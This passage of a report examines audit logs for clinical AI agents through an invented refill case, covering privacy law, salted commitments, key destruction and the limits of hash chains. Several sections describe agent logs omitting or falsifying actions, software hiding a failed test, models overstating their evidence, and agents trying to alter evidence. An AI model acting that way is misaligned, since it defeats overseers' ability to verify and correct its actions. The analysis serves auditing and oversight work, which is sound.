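In *MedBeads*, Nakajima (2026) proposes an immutable store of patient data built specifically for clinical agents. He argues that existing records, designed for human readers, give agents fragments without enough context. The proposal addresses what an agent reads, which was the source of the problem in the refill case. He also describes the use of autonomous agents in real health care as still fundamentally limited, so there has been little live activity to log.

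Adapting the older designs would take more than adding a new type of user. In the ledger Kask and colleagues propose, the refill agent could not enter anything under its own name because it is not in the register of health workers. If it used the doctor's credentials, every hospital would approve the transaction and store the same entry, which would name the wrong actor.

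## Permanent records, patient privacy and the right to erasure

If an agent's log entry names the wrong patient, copying it to every member of a shared ledger spreads the mistake and makes it harder to remove. Even a correct entry may reveal a diagnosis or a visit to a particular clinic. Patients may have a legal right to have such data corrected or erased, and European law limits how long a hospital can keep it. These rules conflict with a hash chain, because removing an entry breaks the link to the next one.

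### Correcting a chart and erasing a log entry

Suppose the laboratory discovers that it misread the refill patient's October 2025 test and that her eGFR was 44, not 54. It adds a corrected version of the result to her chart. The log entry for step 2 should stay as it is, because the agent did receive the value 54 that Monday. Changing the entry to 44 would make the log false and hide why the refill looked routine.

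The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), leaves room for this distinction. Article 5 requires personal data to be accurate "having regard to the purposes for which they are processed", and the log's purpose is to show what the agent read. Article 16 gives people the right to have inaccurate data corrected and incomplete data completed, for example with a supplementary statement.

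If the log entry itself is wrong, the hospital can add a later entry that cancels it, although the original remains. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's national privacy regulators, accepts this method in some cases in its *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026). The board adopted the guidelines in July after a public consultation.

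American law also lets a provider correct a record without deleting the original, and HIPAA contains no general right to erasure. Under section 164.526 of the HIPAA Privacy Rule, a patient can ask a provider to amend the records it uses to make decisions about her. If the provider agrees, it identifies the affected records and attaches or links the amendment. It can refuse if it considers the record accurate and complete, and the patient can then submit a statement of disagreement. An audit log may fall outside this right if nobody uses it to make decisions about patients.

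Adding a correction doesn't help when a patient objects to the data being in the log at all. Suppose an agent opened the wrong patient's chart and copied an HIV result from it into the log. A later entry could explain the error, but anyone with access to the log could still read the result.

Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right to erasure in several situations, including when an organisation no longer needs the data or has used them unlawfully. The exceptions listed in the Irish Data Protection Commission's *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)* include legal obligations, public health and legal claims. The public-health exception also refers to the GDPR's provision on medical diagnosis and treatment. A hospital that must by law keep treatment logs for a set period can therefore usually refuse to erase them during that time. The refill patient's lawsuit would also be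 a reason to keep her log.

These exceptions apply only while the hospital needs the data. According to the EDPB, the hospital must erase the data or make them anonymous once that need ends, and it cannot simply choose the lifetime of a blockchain as the retention period. It also cannot keep the data on the grounds that deletion is technically impossible. Every entry in the hospital's log will eventually reach the end of its retention period, even if the hospital receives few valid requests for erasure.

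### Guessing what a hash represents

The usual solution is to keep the entries in the hospital and put only their hashes on a ledger. Heston claims that this fully preserves privacy. OriginStamp, a timestamping company, says that doing this for agent logs "satisfies GDPR data minimization requirements". Unlock Blockchain, a trade publication, calls a system for insurance claims "privacy- and compliance-aligned" because its ledger holds only hashes, timestamps and minimal metadata.

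The claim is wrong if someone can guess the original data. Suppose a hospital publishes the hash of a patient's eight-digit record number. A computer that calculates a billion hashes per second can try every possible number:

- Possible record numbers: 10⁸ = 100 million
- Time to try them all: 10⁸ ÷ 10⁹ per second = 0.1 seconds

The number whose hash matches is the patient's. The refill patient's number, 40718, has only five digits, so the same search would take a ten-thousandth of a second.

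A full log entry has more unknowns, but it may still be guessable. Suppose an entry contains a five-digit patient number, an eGFR between 1 and 150, and a time to the nearest second on a known day. That gives about 1.3 trillion combinations (100,000 × 150 × 86,400), which the computer could try in 22 minutes. This assumes the guesser knows the format and the other fields, as a former employee might. If they also know the patient's number, the search takes about 13 milliseconds.

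The contents of a whole batch are much harder to guess from its hash, because the guesser has to get every entry right at once. But a Merkle proof reveals hashes from inside the batch. To prove that entry 5 is in the eight-entry tree used earlier, the hospital must give the lawyer a₆, the hash of an entry about another patient's appointment. She could then test guesses about that entry.

The Flight Recorder may have a similar weakness. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that an auditor can verify an event's record without learning anything about its content, but the record includes a hash of that content. They do not describe adding a secret value before hashing, so an auditor could test guesses about short or predictable content. The record also shows the tool's name and the time in plain text.

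### Adding a secret random value

The hospital can prevent guessing by adding a secret random value, called a salt, to each entry before hashing it:

1. The software generates a random 256-bit value, r, for the entry.
2. It calculates c = H(r, entry).
3. It places c in the log's chain or Merkle tree and stores r with the entry inside the hospital.
4. In a dispute, the hospital gives the lawyer the entry and r. She recalculates c and checks that it matches.

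The value c is a salted commitment, which binds the hospital to one version of the entry without revealing its contents. Anyone testing a guess about the entry must also guess r, which has about 10⁷⁷ possible values. Trying them all at a billion hashes per second would take more than 10⁶⁰ years.

Each entry needs its own salt. If the hospital reused one, revealing it for the refill would let the lawyer test guesses about every other patient. The salt must also stay secret, unlike the salts many password databases store beside the hashes. OriginStamp recommends putting a nonce, a number used only once, in each entry so that identical actions produce distinct records. A counter would make the records distinct, but it would not stop anyone from guessing the rest of the entry.

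The EDPB considers unsalted hashes generally insufficient to protect personal data on a public blockchain, and it still regards a salted hash as personal data. It is more positive about "perfectly hiding" commitments, which could match any possible content, so no amount of computing can reveal the original. Once the hospital deletes the entry and its random value, the commitment is useless.

The drawback of this guarantee for an audit log is that if a commitment is compatible with every possible entry, someone with unlimited computing power could find a random value that makes it match a false one. No commitment scheme can both hide the entry and prevent this substitution against such an opponent. Ordinary computers cannot find such a value for a well-designed scheme, but a hospital that keeps logs for decades has to consider future computers.

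### What outsiders can still see

Salting does not hide the activity around an entry. The table gives some examples of what a person watching a ledger might learn.

| Visible detail | Possible inference | Way to reduce the exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Time | A man seen entering the clinic at 14:00 received a prescription at 14:20 | Anchor at fixed intervals |
| Volume | A small clinic had an unusual number of urgent cases overnight | Add dummy entries or hide the entry count |
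| Role | A psychiatrist approved the order | Submit every anchor from one hospital account |
| Department | A known patient attended the cancer clinic | Leave department labels off the ledger |

The ledger described in *Blockchain for the eHealth Sector* (2026) exposes much more than a Flight Recorder anchor does. It stores hashes, metadata and information about access and updates to all healthcare data, while the anchor reveals no details of individual events.

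Anchoring each approval immediately, as Brömme proposes, can reduce privacy by revealing when it took place. He warns that anchoring every message could expose private information unnecessarily. An hourly batch would be slower but would hide the time of the metformin approval among many other events.

Phuyal and colleagues consider public blockchains generally unsuitable for metadata about patients' consent. Even if the ledger replaces names with codes, computers around the world receive copies that their owners have no need to see. The EDPB likewise prefers permissioned ledgers and would allow public ones only if the purpose requires public access. These objections are strong for a ledger that lists individual accesses but weaker for one that stores only a salted batch hash each hour, which reveals little about any patient.

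### Showing an auditor selected events

The refill patient's lawyer needs five entries, but the batch of 100 that contains them may concern 20 other patients. The Flight Recorder can encrypt each event with its own key, so that the hospital can open some events and keep the rest closed. It calculates the keys in two stages:

- Kₜ = HKDF(master secret, batch t)
- kₜ,ᵢ = HKDF(Kₜ, event i)

HKDF is a standard method for deriving one key from another. Anyone with the batch key, Kₜ, can calculate every event key in that batch, but nobody can calculate the batch key from an event key. The hospital gives the lawyer the five event keys. She decrypts the five entries, checks them against the hashes in the log, and uses the Merkle proofs to confirm that they belong to the anchored batch.

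This protects the other patients only if the hospital can keep the batch key secret. If a court orders the hospital to hand over Kₜ, the recipient can open all 100 events. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore claim selective disclosure only for cooperative audits. They suggest that future versions use zero-knowledge proofs, which could show that an event complied with a policy without revealing the event.

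### Erasure by destroying keys

Encryption also offers a way to erase an entry without breaking the chain. The log must hold only a salted commitment to the content, with the encrypted content stored separately. When the retention period ends, the hospital can:

1. Destroy every copy of the entry's key and salt.
2. Delete the encrypted entry from its storage. Any copy left on an old backup is unreadable without the key.
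3. Record the destruction in the log, with the time, the reason and the person who authorised it, but without the patient's identity.

After an entry's content is erased, the later hashes still match because the chain never contained that content. Investigators can check the neighbouring entries, but they can no longer establish what the erased one contained.

In the Flight Recorder, deleting an event key doesn't erase any data, because the hospital can recalculate the key from Kₜ. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore specify that the hospital must destroy or replace the batch-key material. Deleting Kₜ isn't enough if the master secret still exists, because the hospital can use it to produce the same Kₜ again.

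To erase one event from a log with 1,000 batches of 100 events each, the hospital could calculate and save the keys for the other 99 events in that batch and for the other 999 batches. It would then destroy the batch's key and the master secret, and create a new master secret for future events.

A separate random key for each event would be simpler. At 32 bytes each, 100,000 keys would take only 3.2 megabytes. The hospital would still have to back up the keys, since losing them would destroy the log, and it would later have to find and delete every backup.

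Key destruction also gives a dishonest operator a way to hide evidence. When the refill patient falls ill, an administrator could destroy the key to step 2 and claim to be protecting her privacy, and every hash would still match. The hospital could guard against this by requiring a second person to approve each key's destruction and by suspending all destruction once someone complains. The GDPR's exception for legal claims makes the suspension easier to justify.

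### Whether destroying the keys is enough

Those who argue that deleting the key is enough point out that nobody can read the data without it. The EDPB accepts that deleting the key makes encrypted data unintelligible, provided that nobody has copied the key and the encryption remains secure. It also allows an organisation to satisfy an erasure request by making data on a blockchain effectively anonymous. If the hospital has destroyed everything that could link a commitment to the patient, removing the commitment itself would do little for her privacy.

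The opposing argument is that encrypted personal data are still personal data. Someone may have copied the key before the hospital destroyed it, or researchers may later break the encryption. The EDPB warns that if a blockchain keeps the data indefinitely, even the best encryption will become outdated. It advises against putting encrypted or hashed personal data on a blockchain, but recommends keyed hashes or commitments where an on-chain record is necessary.

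Some respondents to the consultation asked the EDPB to recognize particular cryptographic methods as fully compliant, but it did not accept these requests (EDPB, 2026). Bindschaedler and colleagues don't claim that their method is legally sufficient either, since that depends on the jurisdiction, the retention policy and whether someone can link the remaining metadata to a person.

If the encrypted entries are on a public blockchain, destroying the keys may only delay disclosure, because anyone can copy the entries and wait for the encryption to fail. A hospital could much more easily defend keeping the entries on its own systems and sending only salted batch hashes outside. It could then delete the entries along with the keys and salts, leaving no encrypted entry for anyone to break later.

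The legal status of the remaining hash is less clear. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) states that the same data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another. An independent witness that holds a batch hash and has no realistic way to identify a patient might therefore hold anonymous data. But if the witness processes the hash on the hospital's behalf, the test is whether the hospital can identify patients. The draft is hard to reconcile with the blockchain guidelines, adopted on the same day, which treat hashes of personal data as personal data without making this distinction.

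These rules may change. Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) reports that the consultation on the draft guidelines runs until 30 October. The European Commission has also proposed changing the definition of personal data. According to the National Law Review, the EDPB and the EU's data protection supervisor expressed "marked unease" about that proposal in February. For now, a hospital would be safer treating its anchored hashes as personal data.

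### Clinicians' privacy

An agent's log also records how clinicians work. In the refill case, the authorization server recorded Dr Ortiz's approval at 09:15:58. If it had sent the request to her phone at 09:15:51, the log would show that she approved it in seven seconds. A manager could use a year of such entries to rank doctors by how quickly they approve orders.

Under the EDPB draft, information can relate to a person if someone uses it, or is likely to use it, to evaluate that person. The approval times would therefore be Dr Ortiz's personal data as well as part of the patient's record. Article 5 of the GDPR also restricts the use of data for purposes incompatible with the original one. If the hospital told staff that it kept the log to investigate incidents, it would need a separate justification for using the log to rank staff.

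Seven seconds could mean that Dr Ortiz didn't read the request, or that she had just reviewed the chart on another screen. The patient's lawyer has good reason to ask which it was. A manager who sees only the average time could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

A ledger can make this monitoring harder to limit. If each doctor signs ledger transactions directly, her public key appears beside every approval. The EDPB treats such a key as personal data when someone can connect it to her, and retention limits apply to the key and the transactions she signed. The hospital can avoid this by keeping her signature inside the entry and sending all anchors from its own account.

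Erasure can also harm the clinician. If the hospital destroyed the key to the stored copy of Dr Ortiz's screen at the patient's request, Dr Ortiz would lose her best evidence that the agent showed her the older kidney value. Separate keys for each field would let an investigator see that value without seeing how long she took to approve the order, but they would not resolve the conflict between the patient's request and her defence, which depends on the patient's laboratory result.

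## Whether an unaltered log is complete and true

Suppose the hospital kept every entry and every key, and three independent witnesses accepted each checkpoint of the refill agent's log. The patient's lawyer could be confident that nobody had changed the entries since that Monday. She still wouldn't know whether the log records everything the agent did, or whether the entries are accurate.

### Integrity, completeness and truth

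A hospital that calls its log "reliable" could be making any of three claims, and each can fail while the other two hold.

| Claim | Usual name | How it could fail in the refill case | Do the hashes reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has changed the entries since the software wrote them | Integrity | An administrator deletes the entry for step 2 | Yes, if an outside party holds an earlier checkpoint |
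| Every relevant action has an entry | Completeness | The agent texts the patient "your kidney tests look fine" through a messaging service that nobody connected to the log | No |
| Each entry matches what happened | Truth | The entry for step 2 reads "kidney function reviewed", but the agent read only last October's result | No |

The text message could do more harm than the deletion, because a patient who has just read that her kidneys are fine has little reason to ring the clinic about her new test. The software calculates hashes from the entries in the log, so an action that was never logged does not change the hashes.

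The entry "kidney function reviewed" is technically true, since the agent did review a kidney result, but most readers would assume it means the latest one. Because the entry fits either result, it is harder to disprove than a false entry.

Financial auditors make a similar distinction. Zhao notes that an international auditing standard separates occurrence, meaning that the recorded events happened, from completeness, meaning that the books contain every event. Designers of agent logs often promise much less. Bindschaedler and colleagues list completeness as a non-goal of the Flight Recorder, which protects only events that reach it. Brömme warns that compromised recording software could suppress a real message and anchor a harmless substitute, in which case the anchor would still be valid but would prove only that the substitute had not changed.

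### Two histories with the same log

Better cryptography cannot close this gap. Zhao proves this by comparing two possible histories, as in the proof about approvals. The proof starts from an auditable claim, which specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period, the records and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. "Our agent is safe" is too vague to audit. For the refill agent, an auditable claim might be: "Every order the agent sent to a pharmacy in September 2026 had a doctor's prior grant for that drug, dose and patient." The auditor finds the claim supported, contradicted or undecidable.

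Zhao's model makes these assumptions:

- The audited party is the agent and the team that runs it. It writes its own log and may leave out an action, but it never records an action that it did not take.
- An independent writer, such as a gateway run by another team, accurately records whatever passes through it. The audited party cannot alter those records.
- A "world" is one possible history of the period, including all the records, that fits these assumptions.
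- A decision rule is "sound" if it never returns a wrong "supported" or a wrong "contradicted".

Now take two worlds that differ by one order:

| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Orders the agent sent | A and B, both with grants | A and B with grants, and C without one |
| Entries in the agent's log | A and B | A and B |
| Hashes, signatures and checkpoints | Valid | Valid, and identical to those in World 1 |
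| Is the claim true? | Yes | No |

An auditor who has only the agent's log must return the same verdict in both worlds. Because "supported" would be wrong in World 2 and "contradicted" would be wrong in World 1, a sound rule must return "undecidable". Zhao calls this the same-records lemma.

The same argument applies to any month in which the claim is true but the agent could have sent one more order without a grant, left it out of the log, and changed no independent record. Had it done so, the claim would be false and the auditor would read exactly the same records, so no sound rule can return "supported" from those records. Signatures, hash chains and outside checkpoints make no difference if they cover only entries that the audited party submits. The agent's team never submitted an entry for order C, so the witness's checkpoint is genuine whether or not the agent sent that order.

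The proof concerns rules that are never wrong, a stricter standard than courts and auditors use. Zhao leaves out sampling and materiality (how large an error must be before it matters), both of which let an auditor reach a conclusion while accepting some risk of error. A court might decide that a log is probably complete because the software has worked well for years, but evidence of that track record has to come from outside the log. An auditor who checks 200 random log entries will never pick an order that was not logged. Financial auditors therefore start from outside sources, such as third-party confirmations, and trace them into the books.

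The assumption that the audited party never invents an action is generous, because the hospital staff who set up the faulty look-up in the refill dispute would benefit from a false entry showing that the agent read the 27 and ignored it. Zhao's result still holds without the assumption, since "supported" becomes even harder to justify. But the auditor could no longer treat an incriminating entry in the agent's log as proof that the agent did what the entry describes.

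Refuting the claim takes much less evidence than supporting it. If the gateway recorded the agent sending order C, and the authorization server's complete log for the period has no grant covering that order, these records show that the agent broke the rule. The auditor can then return "contradicted" even if many other records are missing. To return "supported", she has to rule out any violation during the month, so she needs an independent record that would contain every order and has to match each order to a grant.

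If the hospital has lost part of the grant log, a missing grant does not establish a violation, because the grant may have been in the lost part. Zhao recommends reporting the loss as a separate record-keeping failure. A hospital that expects to defend its agent has a strong reason to keep independent records, because its own log can help prove a violation but cannot rule one out.

### Reconciling the agent's log with the EHR and the pharmacy

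In Zhao's invented case of the four emails, the firm's mail gateway recorded one more email than the agent's log did. An auditor could make the same comparison for prescriptions. The table shows five invented orders from September and which systems have a record of each.

| Order | Agent's log | EHR | Pharmacy | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metformin | Yes | Yes | Yes | The order went through as logged |
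| Lisinopril | Yes | Yes | No | The transmission failed, or the pharmacy's records are incomplete |
| Atorvastatin | No | Yes | Yes | The agent's software dropped the entry, the agent acted outside its logged route, or a person used the agent's account |
| Amlodipine | No | No | Yes | Someone or something sent the order without using the EHR |
| Levothyroxine | Yes | No | No | The attempt failed, or the entry is false |

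The auditor has to compare the logs in both directions. If she starts from the agent's log, she finds that nobody received the levothyroxine order, but she misses the atorvastatin and the amlodipine. If she starts from the pharmacy's records, she finds those two but misses the levothyroxine.

The atorvastatin order corresponds to Zhao's fourth email, which could not be decided because the account was shared. If the refill agent has its own identity and the gateway records it, the auditor can reach a verdict on the order. If the agent sent the order without a grant, the hospital's claim about the whole month is false.

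Matching the records takes preparation because each system may give the same order a different number, and two patients may receive the same drug and dose within a minute of each other. Zhao recommends logging a correlation identifier, a shared reference number, every time the agent sends something.

This comparison would still miss the reassuring text message, because neither the EHR nor the pharmacy handled it. The messaging company's delivery records could reveal it. Zhao proposes that standards require each deployment to name a second writer for every class of consequential action and to compare the records routinely.

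Which records count as independent depends on who is under suspicion. Zhao accepts a gateway run by another team in the same firm, which is sensible if the hospital's board wants to know whether its AI team follows the rules. The patient's lawyer suspects the whole hospital, which may control the gateway and the EHR log as well as the agent's log, so the pharmacy's records are better evidence for her than those of the gateway or the EHR.

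### Tests on coding agents

Most agent software does not come with an independent record. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined the source code of 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software. Three keep an append-only log that the software writes about itself, and the other 13 keep neither kind of record. An AI model judged the code. A second model, from another company, agreed on 15 of the 16 frameworks and gave the remaining one partial credit. People checked some of the study's other judgements, but not this one.

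The researchers then ran five of these products on 14 programming tasks. While an agent worked, a separate process recorded everything that passed between the agent's software and the model, every program that started, and every file that changed. The researchers could compare this outside log with the agent software's own record.

In one test, they deliberately made an agent's software keep false records. In 14 runs the record left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it contained a sentence the model had never produced. The software's own hash chain verified all 28 records, while comparison with the outside log showed that every one was false. The chain was bound to detect none of them, because the software hashed the false entries as it wrote them and nobody changed them afterwards. The test illustrates Zhao's proof with working software but adds little to it.

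A gap that nobody created on purpose is more informative. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, accepts one tool call per reply. When the model sent several at once, the software rejected the reply, asked for a single call, and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. For this and one other reason, SWE-agent dropped tool calls from the record in 19 of 28 runs with one of the models, though nothing in those records was false. Across 365 unaltered records from all five products, Dai and colleagues found 33 that would mislead a reader, nearly all from SWE-agent.

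The same fault could change the outcome of the refill dispute. Suppose the model asked for the latest eGFR and the medication list in one reply, the software rejected the reply, and the model then asked only for the medication list. It would appear from the log that the model never tried to look up the new result.

Reading a record carefully is a poor substitute for comparing it with a second one. Dai and colleagues altered one place in each of 115 records and asked three AI models and a group of volunteers to judge whether each was genuine.

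| Reader | Altered records flagged | Unaltered records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Volunteers, by majority of three | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught the most alterations, but it also flagged two in five genuine records. These rates apply to subtle changes, because the researchers refined the alterations until a strong model could not tell the altered copy from the original when given both. The volunteers were acquaintances of the researchers, so trained auditors might do better.

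The AI readers were much better at explaining what had gone wrong. Given the record, they correctly named the fault in the code in 74% to 91% of runs. But they overstated the share of their evidence that came from sources other than the agent's own words by 18 to 55 percentage points. A hospital that asked a model to review its agent logs might get a convincing and often correct explanation without learning whether the log itself was sound.

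The outside log did far better. For 84 new runs with a model from another company, the researchers fixed all their comparison rules in advance, and the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations with no false alarms. In an earlier set of runs, it caught 109 of 115 alterations, but under the exemptions chosen beforehand it also flagged 37 of 115 genuine records. Most of these false alarms came from a final tool result that the software had no reason to send back to the model. After the researchers added exemptions, the comparison flagged only one genuine record. A hospital should expect a similar period of false alarms while its staff learn what each system normally leaves out.

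In the test most relevant to the refill, software changed a test program's result from a fail to a pass before the model saw it, and then logged the pass. The record of traffic with the model could not expose the change, because the model had received a pass. The separate record of how the test program ended exposed it in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide, with no false alarms in 14 control runs. The hospital needs both kinds of record to locate the fault in the refill case, because a record of the model's input would show only the 54, while the EHR's own log would show that it had also returned the 27.

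These results come from programming tasks of at most seven minutes each, not from clinical work. They also depend on an honest operator, since whoever runs the outside log could rewrite it. As a partial check, the researchers obtained the model provider's stored copies of all 708 calls in one set of runs, and every copy matched the outside log exactly. A hospital's model provider could likewise confirm which eGFR the model received, if its contract lets it keep patient data long enough.

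### Where a second record can come from

Agents may also try to alter the evidence, as the research organisations METR and Redwood Research found in July's attack on Hugging Face. Another component should therefore keep the second record somewhere the agent cannot write.

A gateway can provide a complete record only if the agent cannot bypass it. Dai and colleagues enforced this by giving each of the 84 runs a network whose only exit was through the logging component, and no other outside connection succeeded. A hospital agent is harder to confine because its work may involve the patient website, text messages, phone calls, fax and other agents. The hospital could check with pharmacies and messaging companies for anything that arrived without a matching gateway entry. Even so, Zhao does not think anyone can prove that no action bypassed every recorded path.

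The EHR can log every look-up and order without relying on the agent, but it misses reads from a copy of the chart in a research database or temporary store. It also records only what it returned, which may differ from what reached the model. The EHR vendor has its own stake in the refill dispute, so the lawyer would want an outside checkpoint of the EHR log as well.

Remote attestation checks the recording software itself. A security chip in the server hashes the software as it loads and signs the hash with a key that stays inside the chip. A remote auditor then compares the hash with that of the approved version. Brömme suggests this approach for checking the state of recording components. It could reveal that someone had installed a modified recorder, but it would not have revealed the gaps in SWE-agent's records, because that software was running as released. An auditor who relies on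 attestation still has to assume that someone has tested the approved version properly and that every event reaches it.

The EHR log and the pharmacy's records are the obvious first sources to check the refill agent's log against, since the two organisations already keep them. A gateway that records calls to the model would then cover the steps between reading the chart and placing the order. Brömme also proposes checking regularly that the log contains all the expected events, provided an independent source determines what to expect. For example, the log should contain a look-up, a proposal and an approval for each order the pharmacy receives from the agent.

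### Gaps in everyday clinical work

Even a well-built logging system records only what people and software do through it, and hospital work often goes around it.

When an EHR is down, staff write on paper and type up their notes later. The log may then show one clerk entering 40 orders at three in the afternoon, although several doctors made those decisions during the morning. An agent could cause a different problem if it kept working from a saved copy of the chart. A copy from before 8 September would contain the refill patient's value of 54 but not the later 27, and the EHR would have no record of the agent reading it. The hospital could pause the agent during outages, or at least have it log the date of the copy it used.

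Shared logins make a complete log misleading about who acted. Imprivata's *Authentication Issues Cost Frontline Organizations Thousands of Working Hours Each Year* (2026) reports a survey of 700 IT and security leaders in four countries. A third had seen frontline workers share credentials, and 40% had seen them stay logged in to avoid signing in again. Only 40% were very confident that they could attribute access to the right person. Imprivata sells login systems, and its figures are not hospital rates because the respondents also came from manufacturing and other industries. If Dr Ortiz leaves a shared ward computer logged in and a colleague approves the next refill, the authorization server could record a valid grant in Dr Ortiz's name.

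Pasted text hides where information came from. Suppose a doctor asks a chatbot to summarise a letter from another hospital and pastes "eGFR 54, stable" into her note. The EHR logs her edit but not her use of the chatbot. If the refill agent later relies on the note, the investigator can trace the number only to the doctor.

An agent that the hospital never approved may have no log at all. Bettelheim reported the 72% figure for deployments without formal IT approval, but TechTarget's *Shadow AI prevalent, as 72% of health orgs deploy without IT approval* adds that the leaders surveyed said this happens "occasionally". The figure therefore does not mean that 72% of agents lack approval, or that unapproved use is routine at 72% of organisations. Imprivata also sponsored this survey.

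The same survey found that 37% of respondents gave agents identities and permissions in an ad hoc or unapproved way. Yet 86% were confident that they could see, or would soon be able to see, what their agents were doing. Some of that confidence is probably misplaced, since an IT department can't monitor an agent it doesn't know about.

In 2024 an unapproved AI meeting assistant joined a meeting of hospital doctors in Ontario through a recurring calendar invitation, transcribed discussions of seven patients and emailed a summary to 65 people, according to Bettelheim. Brinsa (2026), in *Hospital AI Agents Are Logging In as Doctors*, adds that the invitation was still on the calendar of a physician who had left the hospital 15 months earlier. The assistant took the information from the conversation and didn't need to open a chart. Even a perfect EHR audit log could therefore have contained nothing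 about the leak, and the email system would have been a better place to look for evidence of it.

### Comparing audit logs with observed work

Researchers have tested how well EHR audit logs match what clinicians do. *Opportunities to use electronic health record audit logs to improve cancer care* describes time-and-motion studies as the gold standard for such tests. In these studies, an observer follows clinicians and notes when each task starts and ends.

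*Evaluating the Impact of a Point-of-Care Cardiometabolic Clinical Decision Support Tool* compared observers' times with the audit log's for 101 patient visits. For events in the EHR, such as starting check-in or logging in, the average differences were small. The log was also more complete than the observers' records, which included the physician's login in only about three-quarters of the visits. The observers also noted when the physician walked into the room, but the published comparison gives no matching time from the log. The study supports using audit logs to time work in the EHR, but it did not test whether the physician read what was on the screen.

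*Using event logs to observe interactions with electronic health records*, a review of research with these logs, found the same limits across many studies. In 22 of the articles, researchers warned that the logs miss physical and digital work outside the EHR. In 13, they reported that the logs had too little detail to follow complex workflows, and in 15 they called for interviews or similar methods to learn why people did what they did. In 17, they argued that current measures may systematically underestimate EHR use, such as the time clinicians spend reviewing charts.

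These studies measured people, and their results may not carry over to AI agents. An agent does all its work through software, so a second log could in principle record a much larger share of its work than an EHR records of a doctor's. But an agent may use several systems within a second, too fast for an observer with a stopwatch to follow. The closest equivalent to such an observer is the outside log used by Dai and colleagues. A hospital could make the same comparison during a trial, before anyone has to rely on the agent's log in a dispute. It could give the refill agent test patients with two kidney results each and check whether the EHR, the gateway and the agent's software all record the same look-ups.

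## What law and standards require of clinical logs

None of the rules described here requires a hospital to keep a clinical log on a blockchain. Most require a log, fewer require it to be protected from later changes, and only the US rule on controlled drugs prescribes a cryptographic method.

| Rule | Does it require a log? | Does it protect the log from change? | Does it require cryptography or a blockchain? |
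|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA Security Rule (US) | Yes, of activity in systems that hold patient data | Indirectly, if the log contains patient data | No |
| EHR certification criteria (US) | Yes, including look-ups | Yes, and the software must detect alterations | No, but the guidance encourages hashing |
| 21 CFR Part 11 (US, records for the drug regulator) | Yes, when someone creates, changes or deletes a record | Yes | No, though it suggests digital signatures for some systems |
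| Controlled-drug prescribing rule (US) | Yes | Yes | A digital signature on each prescription, but no blockchain |
| AI Act (EU, high-risk systems) | Yes | Only through general security duties | No |
| European Health Data Space (EU, EHR systems) | Yes, of access to patient data | Only through general security duties | No |

### HIPAA

The Security Rule applies to hospitals and to "business associates", such as a vendor whose agent handles patient data for a hospital. eCFR's *Technical safeguards* requires both to have mechanisms that "record and examine activity" in systems containing electronic patient data. It doesn't list the fields a log must contain, so a hospital could comply without recording which kidney result the refill agent read.

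The rule also requires a unique name or number for tracking each user. If the agent signs in as Dr Ortiz, the hospital will find it hard to show that it can tell the two apart.

A separate standard requires the hospital to protect patient data from improper alteration or destruction. It doesn't mention logs, but it probably covers an entry that contains the refill patient's name and eGFR. An electronic mechanism for checking that nobody has altered the data is "addressable", which means the hospital must either adopt it or document why it is not reasonable. A hash chain would be one such mechanism.

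HIPAA also requires organisations to review their audit logs regularly and to keep required documentation for six years. This documentation includes policies and written records of required activities. The rule does not explicitly mention raw audit logs, but a cautious hospital would keep them for six years too. The section reproduced in Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Security Regulations* requires a hospital to have a written agreement with each business associate. The hospital could use that agreement to secure access to the agent vendor's logs.

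In January 2025 the US health department proposed abolishing the "addressable" category and requiring more detailed logging. As of 9 July 2026, the text in force had not been amended since 2013, so hospitals were still subject to the older, looser wording.

### Certified EHRs

The federal criteria for certifying EHRs are stricter. Certification is voluntary for vendors, but hospitals need certified software to take part in a Medicare programme that affects their payments. In 2024, 99% of hospitals reported having a certified EHR, according to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026).

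The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs the programme. ONC's *Auditable events and tamper-resistance* (2024) sets out the criterion for audit logs:

- The log must be on by default. If the software allows anyone to turn it off, only a limited set of users may do so, and the software must record the change.
- The EHR must not be able to change, overwrite or delete entries. A hospital may still purge old logs after the legal retention period.
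- The EHR must be able to detect whether someone has altered the log, including from outside the EHR, for example by exploiting the operating system to edit the database.

The last requirement amounts to tamper evidence, but vendors can choose how to provide it. ONC describes hashing as "one method" and encourages using SHA-2 (the family that includes SHA-256) or something at least as strong. An earlier version of the page, ONC's *Auditable events and tamper-resistance* (2020), labels this "Not required, but recommended".

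The criterion does not require a checkpoint outside the hospital, so an administrator with enough access could still rebuild the log of a certified EHR. The certificate is also weak evidence that the detection works. Since 2017, vendors have only had to attest that they comply, and the certification body checks that they have attested but does not test the log.

ONC relies on parts of ASTM E2147-18, a specification for health audit logs from the standards body ASTM International, to define what the log must contain. The log must record additions, deletions, changes, queries, printing and copying, with times from a synchronised clock. It must also record changes to users' privileges. ONC expects enough detail to reconstruct the sequence of changes to a patient's chart, and enough about each search to reveal, for example, that an employee was looking for famous patients.

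Log entries for look-ups need much less detail. The ASTM standard requires the category of data, such as "test results" or "pharmacy data", and ONC's guide confirms that an entry can record that someone opened the medication list without naming a drug. By the same reasoning, the entry for step 2 could meet the criterion with the words "refill agent opened test results", but that would not settle the dispute.

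Under the guide, a software program that interacts directly with the EHR counts as a user, so the refill agent's look-ups belong in the log. The criterion does not cover what the agent's own software later passes to the model, because that happens outside the EHR. ONC also excludes copying and pasting through Microsoft Windows, so a certified EHR does not have to record the source of pasted text.

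Modules certified only for connecting other software to the EHR can meet a shorter version of the criterion, described in ONC's *Auditing actions on health information* (2020). Many agents will reach the chart through such a connection, so a hospital should ask its vendor which version applies to the connection its agents use.

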